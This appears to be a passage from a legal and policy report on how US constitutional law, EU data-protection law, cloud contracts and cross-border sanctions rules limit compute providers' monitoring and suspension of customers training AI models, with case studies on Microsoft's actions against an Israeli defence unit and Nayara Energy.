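A hash match indicates that a file is the same as one somebody has already seen. A telemetry alert about an AI workload is much weaker evidence, because the classifier gives only a probability and nobody has looked at that customer's code before. An investigator who opened the code after an alert would learn a great deal that the provider didn't know. The reasoning in *Miller* therefore gives little support for a warrantless search after such an alert, even in the Sixth Circuit.

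The government could instead use the alert to apply for a warrant, which requires a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. Courts don't translate this into a percentage. In the earlier example, the alert had a one-in-four chance of being right, and evidence that the customer shared an address with shell companies raised the probability to 77%. Including that evidence would make the application much stronger than the alert alone, provided the suspected violation was a crime.

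Lu notes that having an employee review an alert makes the private-search doctrine more likely to apply, but the company must then show that it did the review for its own purposes. The review also takes time, and an employee can't inspect data the customer has encrypted. None of this prevents a provider from cutting off a customer automatically, since a block is not a search. The split between the courts mainly affects how quickly the government can investigate afterwards and whether prosecutors can use what it finds.

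### Privacy in data that someone else holds

A government demand counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Appeals courts have since applied it to internet addresses. Lu expects courts to treat computing purchases and usage logs the same way, because providers use them for routine business.

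The doctrine has narrowed as people store more personal information with technology companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a week of location records from a mobile-phone company. In June 2026, after Lu's article appeared, the Court extended the protection from *Carpenter* to two hours of location data held by Google in *Chatrie v. United States*.

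In *Chatrie*, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they got a warrant for data about phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location by turning on a Google service.

The Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that the location data were extremely revealing and that users had not shared them in the ordinary sense. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on without explaining how often it recorded their location or how the government might get the data. The Court compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably see as their own even when Google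 stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's case for protecting cloud content. Chatbot prompts can reveal a person's health, finances and relationships, so they are far more like private documents than dialled numbers. A company's training data may be less personal, but the Court's own examples included documents on a provider's servers. The decision gives much less support for protecting records of chip-hours. The Court did not overrule the bank and telephone cases, and a record that a company rented 800 chips in March reveals almost nothing about anyone's private life.

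In an opinion no other justice joined, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location data as Chatrie's property. Google's agreement described the data as the user's information and let him edit, export and delete it. Cloud contracts often give customers similar control over their content, so this approach would help a company protect its training data. Gorsuch also wrote that the government searched the data when it compelled Google to look through it, before any officer saw the results. On that view, an order to scan customers' files would be a search even if the provider reported only the matches.

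Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the third-party doctrine should have applied and warned that the decision would unsettle Fourth Amendment law. He also thought the decision would make no difference to Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. The same exception limits how much *Chatrie* can help a suspended cloud customer, and even if a court excluded evidence from the customer's trial, that would not by itself restore the account.

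Encryption may strengthen a customer's claim to privacy. Lu compares it to locking a briefcase, and some lower courts have reasoned similarly. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption doesn't create a right to privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Other commentators have replied that outsiders can translate a language, whereas a good encryption key is practically impossible to guess. This dispute matters less after *Chatrie*, since a customer may now have a reasonable expectation of privacy in cloud documents without encrypting them.

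Foreign companies may have weaker constitutional claims than American ones. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen against a search of his homes in Mexico. A Chinese company with no presence in the United States might also lack protection, although its claim could be stronger if its data were stored there. The Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntary disclosure makes no exception for foreign customers' data. The act also lets providers contest some demands for content on an extra ground if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. A monitoring law aimed at Chinese companies would also affect Americans, because providers would have to check every customer.

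### Consent through the terms of service

A search is lawful without a warrant if the customer voluntarily consents. Providers could seek that consent through their terms of service, but courts disagree on whether agreeing to such terms counts as consent.

In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California found that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting its terms. A Minnesota appeals court held that Dropbox's terms had removed a user's expectation of privacy. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers could expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it some access. The court compared the customers to tenants, who keep their right to privacy even if other people may enter the home for certain purposes.

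Terms of service are more likely to count as a customer's consent if they are clearly worded. A New York federal court distinguished between terms that mentioned law enforcement only in passing and terms that made clear the provider would actively assist it. Lu reviewed the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found no statement that the company would monitor customers' content for law enforcement. Kerr argues that terms of service should not count as consent at all.

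A cloud company could add a clause to its customer contracts saying that it classifies workloads on clusters above 1,000 chips and reports suspected violations to the Commerce Department. The clause would be much better evidence of consent than a chatbot's standard terms, because a company spending millions of dollars on chips normally has lawyers read the contract. But if the government required every provider to include the clause, customers could argue that they had no real choice.

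### Forced reports and forced decryption

The First Amendment protects companies against some laws that compel speech, including disclosure requirements. Courts review these requirements more leniently when the disclosure is commercial, purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A report that a customer used 2,000 chips for 30 days would probably qualify for this lenient review. The government would still have to show that requiring the report relates to a substantial interest, and national security should be enough.

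If Commerce asked providers to identify customers' models that could help hackers, the providers would have to judge both what a model can do and how someone might use it. Lu argues that this judgement may not be purely factual, in which case the government would have to meet a stricter test than for a factual report. Such a request would also burden a provider that had designed its service so that it couldn't see customers' data.

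Lu argues more broadly that the government can't force providers to write software that decrypts customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covered encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Lu reasons that a cloud company expresses its commitment to privacy through its encryption, so an order to build a backdoor would force the company to contradict that message. A court would then uphold the order only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lu thinks a backdoor into every account would fail this test, because very few accounts contain dangerous AI work and violators could add their own encryption.

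In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, partly on First Amendment grounds. The FBI then got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved the dispute.

Critics of Lu's position raise the serious objection that code which simply makes a machine work is not speech. A carmaker's braking software reflects the company's views on safety, but few people would say that a braking standard forces the company to speak. A 1994 law also requires telephone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps, but it generally doesn't make them decrypt a customer's messages if they lack the key, so it is only a partial precedent for a cloud backdoor.

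The Fourth Amendment is probably a better basis than the First for challenging a backdoor into every account, because it protects customers' data directly and doesn't depend on treating working software as speech. Providers would still have reason to raise the First Amendment argument, since it concerns their own rights rather than their customers'.

### How the law would apply to three monitoring designs

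A federal law requiring providers to report each large customer's monthly chip-hours would have the firmest legal basis, though no court has ruled on such a law. The figures are business records, and reporting them is a factual disclosure. A close precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions.

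Congress would still have to reconcile the reports with the Stored Communications Act. It should also let providers challenge individual demands. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels could not get a neutral review before facing a penalty. Monthly totals would be easier to defend than second-by-second logs, which could reveal how often a developer's training runs failed.

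The legal status of compulsory telemetry classification is much less certain. If a law required providers to run a classifier on every large cluster, they would probably be acting as government agents, at least under the Sixth Circuit's compulsion test. A court would then have to decide whether reading the telemetry was a search. The government could argue that a provider is only measuring its own equipment and never sees the customer's code.

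Customers could cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a home by measuring its heat from outside. A classifier also infers private activity from physical measurements. But *Kyllo* relied heavily on the special protection of the home, and customers have a much weaker claim to such protection for a rented server in a commercial data centre. If a court did find a search, the provider couldn't defend it just by pointing to its use of five-second readings, because in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court refused to exempt searches that cover only a short period.

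Congress could improve the design's chances by limiting it to very large clusters and to telemetry that providers already collect. It could also have providers report the classifier's score and error rate, which are facts about the classifier, instead of declaring that a customer had broken the law, a judgement they might not share. A rule requiring providers to record network addresses would need extra care because of the pen-register law.

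Compulsory inspection of training data is also untested, and it is the design most likely to fail. If a law made providers search every large training dataset for dangerous biological sequences, they would be searching customers' content on the government's orders, without any reason to suspect most of those customers. A warrant couldn't authorise this, because it requires probable cause and a specific description of what to search. The government would have to rely on an exception such as the special-needs argument from *Skinner*, but reading a company's confidential data is much more intrusive than measuring its power use. If customers used confidential computing, providers would also need a way to defeat it, which would raise the First Amendment dispute.

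Congress could place the duty to search on developers instead of providers. A developer could test its own data and give the regulator the results, perhaps with an attestation that it had run an approved program. The developer could also contest a demand it considered too broad, which a customer can't do if its provider searches in secret. To investigate an individual suspect, the government can already get a warrant that compels a provider to hand over stored training data, but the provider may have only an encrypted copy.

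## European, contractual and cross-border limits on monitoring and cutting off customers

European data protection law restricts a cloud provider even when it monitors customers for its own reasons, whereas American constitutional limits on monitoring apply only if the provider acts for the government. The European law leaves the provider fairly free to count a company's chips and shut them off under the contract, but makes it much harder to read customers' data, keep detailed records about individuals or send those records to a foreign government. When two governments disagree about a customer, the provider may have no response that is legal in both countries.

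### When usage data are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. It doesn't cover information about companies, such as a record that a German carmaker rented 800 chips in March. A log entry showing that one of the carmaker's engineers started those chips at 2 am is personal data, because it describes what she did. If a researcher rents chips in her own name, even the chips' power readings are personal data if the provider can link them to her account.

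Replacing customers' names with numbers doesn't always take the data outside the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that such pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal for a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people. They remain personal for the company that can match the numbers to names. This would help a central body that added up each customer's computing use across providers, as long as a separate registrar held the names. If the body could legally demand a name whenever a total looked suspicious, the data might be personal for it too.

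In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026, according to Lexgo. The member states decided to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that they would instead add an article on pseudonymised data, under which processors (companies that handle data for someone else) would always be subject to the GDPR. A cloud provider storing a hospital's pseudonymised records would therefore still have to comply with the GDPR.

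None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

### Whose data the provider is handling

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. If a hospital trains a model on patient records in a rented cluster, the hospital is the controller and the compute provider is its processor. Under Article 28, the provider may use the records only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

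If the provider searched the records for breaches of US export rules, it would become a controller for that search and need its own legal basis. The US rules would not provide one, because the GDPR's legal-obligation basis covers only obligations under EU or member-state law.

The provider is the controller of its own account, billing and security records. It can usually process them on the basis of its "legitimate interests", provided the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The GDPR's recitals mention network security and fraud prevention as examples, and EU cybersecurity rules adopted in 2024 require cloud companies to log activity on their systems. These grounds easily cover recording who started 1,000 chips or looking for a stolen access key. Classifying a named researcher's work to enforce an export rule is harder to justify, and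 the provider would have to show that less intrusive data wouldn't be enough.

A model provider is usually the controller of consumers' conversations but a processor for its business customers, so it should write its misuse checks into its contracts with them.

The Digital Omnibus could make it easier to build those checks. According to KIberblick, the member states want the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with safeguards and a right to object. That would give model providers a firmer legal basis for training misuse classifiers on real prompts. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in the training material only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found if technically possible. This could make it harder to train a biology classifier to tell a patient's question from a dangerous one.

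### How long a provider can keep logs

Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The regulation sets no maximum number of days, so the provider has to justify each retention period. The French data protection authority, CNIL, has recommended keeping security logs for six months to a year in most cases.

These limits don't prevent a provider from enforcing a threshold on a training run that outlasts them. The provider can delete the records of individual engineers' actions and keep the company's total chip-hours, which are not personal data. Tax and accounting law also requires it to keep invoices for years. If the provider suspects a violation, it can keep the relevant records for a possible legal claim, even if the person concerned asks it to delete them.

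A government order to keep detailed records on everyone would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecommunications companies keep data about all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The Court objected partly because the directive covered people with no apparent link to serious crime. Records of corporate chip use reveal far less about private life, but a duty to store every chatbot user's prompts would raise a similar objection.

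### Automated suspensions

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It protects people, not companies, so it doesn't apply when a provider's software suspends a corporate cluster. A chatbot's refusal to answer one question is probably too minor to count as a significant effect.

Automatically suspending the account of a freelance programmer who depends on a model for her income could affect her significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The provider may use an automated decision if it is necessary for the contract, but must let her ask for human review and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't require the review to come before the block, so a provider could suspend the account immediately and have someone examine the decision the same day.

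The reviewer has to do more than approve what the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a provider probably couldn't avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every suspension a classifier proposed.

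### Private communications and general monitoring

The EU's ePrivacy Directive bars outsiders from intercepting or storing communications on public networks without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The directive covers telephone companies, internet providers and messaging services. It generally doesn't cover chip rental, which is not mainly a service for carrying signals, or chatbots, which don't connect people with one another. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to search traffic for signs of distributed training, and the directive would be an obstacle to that.

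The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars authorities from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A cloud company may still monitor voluntarily within the limits of the GDPR, and a court can order it to monitor one named customer.

Suppose France required every cloud company to classify all its customers' workloads to find illegal training. The companies could argue that France was forcing them to look for illegal activity across their whole customer base. France might reply that chip telemetry is not information a customer has stored, but the companies have the better argument because the ban on requiring such searches does not depend on the type of evidence. The EU could still create such a duty in a later regulation, though it would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental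 Rights.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting companies to explain a suspension imposed because a customer's information is illegal or breaches their terms. The explanation must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. It is due by the time the restriction starts, so software could send it with the block. Article 17 probably doesn't apply if a provider suspends a customer because of who owns the customer, since that reason is unrelated to the customer's information.

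| Law | Rented computing | Model services |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covers users' activity logs and personal data in customers' files, but not a company's chip-hours | Covers most consumer conversations and account records |
| ePrivacy Directive | Mostly doesn't apply | Mostly doesn't apply, unless people use the service to message one another |
| DSA ban on general monitoring duties | Applies to services that store customers' data | Applies to stored files; unclear for generated answers |
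| DSA duty to give reasons | Applies if the customer's stored information prompted the block | Unclear for chatbots |

### What the large clouds' contracts allow

In their standard contracts, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google promise to limit their own access to customers' content. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, according to Lu, and says that it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. AWS reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation of its acceptable-use policy, but because of its separate promise about content, it would normally have to use its own records to do so.

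The contracts give providers much more freedom to suspend a service than to look inside it.

| Provider | When it can suspend a customer | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The customer breaches the agreement, or its use creates a security risk or could expose AWS to liability | Suspension can take effect as soon as AWS gives notice |
| Google Cloud | The customer doesn't correct a policy violation, or Google needs to protect its service or comply with the law | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; none for urgent cases |
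| Microsoft | The customer violates the acceptable-use policy | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |

Microsoft also promises to suspend only as much of a service as is reasonably necessary. Large customers can negotiate different terms, so a provider needs to know which contract applies before its software suspends service.

A suspension clause is easiest to use when it refers to facts the provider can observe. For example, a contract could let the provider pause any cluster above 1,000 chips until the customer proves who owns it.

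### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance of civilians against a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025 without reading the unit's data. The ban was already part of its standard terms. On 6 August, The Guardian had reported that the unit used Azure to store recordings of phone calls from such surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling (Microsoft, 2025).

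Microsoft's president, Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the investigators examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, while other services continued. It had told the ministry late the week before, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

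These records could show which services the ministry had used and how much, but not what the recordings contained. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that nobody examined the data, so exactly what the unit stored and how it used the material remain unclear.

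The evidence was probably enough for a suspension under the contract, which doesn't require the proof needed for a criminal conviction. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The ministry's position might have been stronger with a specially negotiated contract. The Decoder notes that Amazon and Google have such a contract with the Israeli government, and that they agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep the government's data out of foreign regulators' reach.

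Microsoft's block came 50 days after the Guardian's article and about three years after the storage reportedly began. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged to this unit. Copying that much data takes about 106 days at 10 gigabits per second, or 11 days at 100 gigabits per second. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after its article, and that the unit planned to move it to AWS. The block ended Microsoft's involvement but probably did not stop the surveillance.

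A faster freeze on the data might have preserved evidence, but Microsoft had not yet established a violation. The GDPR also generally requires a processor to return or delete a customer's personal data, as the customer chooses, when the service ends. In December 2025, the campaign group Eko complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft had unlawfully processed data about Palestinians and EU citizens. The regulator confirmed it was assessing the complaint (Al-Monitor, 2025). Eko also cited Microsoft employees' allegations that the company had helped remove evidence from European data centres (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say*, 2025).

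Microsoft has since begun strengthening its checks on national-security customers before it signs a contract, and employees can now report concerns anonymously. Both changes make sense for a provider that has promised not to read customers' content, because its engineers and sales staff may know what a customer is building even when usage records don't show it.

### Nayara Energy

Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest refinery, but it reversed the decision within days. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a 49.13% stake. Microsoft suspended its services, which cut employees off from their official email and company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara had no advance warning, according to Outlook Business.

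Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full and that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions in a statement quoted by S&P Global. Microsoft restored all the services just before the hearing on 30 July, and the case ended, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). So the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

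The sanctions may not have covered the services. EU sanctions generally bind companies incorporated in the EU and apply to business done at least partly there. Microsoft is an American company with a European headquarters in Ireland, so whether the sanctions applied could depend on which subsidiary had signed the contract and where the servers were. When it restored the services, Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

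The same court did rule on a similar suspension by SAP, a German company whose software Nayara used to run its business. On 21 September 2026, it ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume support immediately, according to Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The order is provisional, but the court found that SAP had apparently breached a contract that gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. SAP argued that its German parent could face criminal liability. The court replied that the Indian subsidiary was a separate company and could provide the support itself, as Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports.

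This reasoning makes sense under the contract but may not solve the parent's problem, because if the Indian subsidiary needs software updates or engineers from Germany, someone in Germany may have to help a sanctioned company. The court also gave weight to Nayara's role in meeting about 8% of India's energy needs, so a customer with a less essential business might not get the same order.

Nayara was without SAP's support for about 14 months before the ruling, but without Microsoft's services for less than two weeks. A provider that cuts off a customer under foreign law can therefore face anything from a quick settlement to a long lawsuit. Caps on damages, which are common in cloud contracts, offer little protection if a court orders the provider to restore the service.

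### Orders to disclose

US law requires an American provider that receives a valid order to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. Article 48 of the GDPR, however, recognises a foreign order for personal data only if an international agreement supports it. The provider can still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad, but these are narrow.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends similar protection to non-personal data. Cloud providers must take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing data held in the EU when that access would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a conflicting order only under strict conditions. For example, the order must be specific and proportionate, and a foreign court must be able to review the provider's objection. The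 provider must disclose as little as possible and normally has to tell the customer first, though it may delay this if notice would undermine a law-enforcement investigation.

These rules matter most for content. If an American provider's billing system in Texas already holds records of a German company's chip-hours, those records are no longer only in the EU and contain no personal data. The Data Act would then do little to keep them from the US government.

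China's Data Security Law of 2021 is broader. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's approval. It makes no exception for usage totals, so even a list of rented chips could need approval.

### Orders to block

European law restricts foreign orders to block a customer much less. The Data Act's rules on foreign governments concern access to data, and an order to switch off 1,000 chips doesn't give anyone access to data. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, but it covers only US measures on Cuba and Iran, not US controls on AI chips.

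The blocking statute has already affected Telekom Deutschland, which ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli after the United States reimposed sanctions. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that if the evidence suggests a company acted to comply with sanctions listed in the statute, the company must prove that it had another reason. The Court also allowed national judges to consider whether reversing the termination would cause the company disproportionate economic losses. If the EU ever added US chip controls to the list, a vague reference to "terms of service" would not protect a European cloud provider that appeared to have cut off a customer to comply with them.

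For now, a European provider can usually comply with the November 2026 US rule without breaking EU law. It can't avoid the rule by buying locally made servers, because the controls still apply to the US-origin chips inside them, as Morrison Foerster explains.

China created a more direct conflict in April 2026 by publishing Decree 835. Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States' Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures* describes it as the first regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, to address restrictive measures that foreign states apply beyond their borders. The decree covers foreign actions that China considers contrary to international law and harmful to its interests or its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

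Under a Chinese decree against improper foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction, the government can forbid companies to comply with a foreign measure and put violators on a "malicious entity list", and injured companies can sue, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). China has already issued a blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith. The decree's tools could also apply to export controls, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to consider the decree before they suspend supplies or services.

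Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company and cuts this to 700 to comply with the US rule. If China had forbidden compliance with that rule, the tenant could sue in China. A lawsuit would be a serious threat to an operator with offices or other customers in China, but a much weaker one to an operator with no Chinese assets. Existing operators have time to negotiate because they have until February 2027 to obtain a US licence, but they would have no time under an order that took effect in an hour.

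### What a provider can do within an hour

Suppose an American compute provider receives an is-informed letter at 10 am. The Commerce Department orders it to stop serving a corporate group by 11 am and asks for the group's usage records. The group has subsidiaries in Austin, Frankfurt and Shanghai, and each rents chips from the provider's local subsidiary. Suppose also, for the table, that the American and German contracts allow immediate suspension to comply with US export law.

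| Action | Austin | Frankfurt | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve existing logs | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the suspected violation | Yes, in China |
| Refuse more chips | Yes | Yes | Safely only under a limit that already applied |
| Pause running work | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice | High risk of violating Chinese law |
| Send chip-hours to Commerce | With a court order, a warrant or the customer's consent | After checking the Data Act, if the records are in the EU | Only with Chinese approval |
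| Open the customer's files | With a warrant or the customer's consent | Only on the customer's instructions or under EU or German law | For a US investigation, only with Chinese approval |

The provider can preserve its logs and freeze the group's quotas in Austin and Frankfurt within minutes, then pause the machines there and notify the customers. If the German contract didn't mention US export law, the Frankfurt subsidiary could face a dispute like SAP's, and an hour would be too short to get a reliable legal opinion.

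In Shanghai, the provider may have no option that satisfies both governments. If it continues the service, it risks US penalties, and if it stops, it risks a Chinese lawsuit or sanctions. China's 2021 blocking rules let a company ask for an exemption from a ban on complying with foreign law, but the Commerce Ministry has 30 days to decide. The provider could ask Washington for a licence or more time, but it is unlikely to get either by 11 am.

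For each large account, a provider can record in advance which company signed the contract, which country's law governs it and which actions local lawyers have approved. Software could then pause the Austin and Frankfurt machines and immediately send the Shanghai case to a lawyer. The provider could also write the same limit into every large customer's contract, such as a cap of 500 chips until the customer proves who owns it. If the Shanghai subsidiary had not done so, the provider could refuse it more chips under a rule that applied to all large customers and predated the American order.
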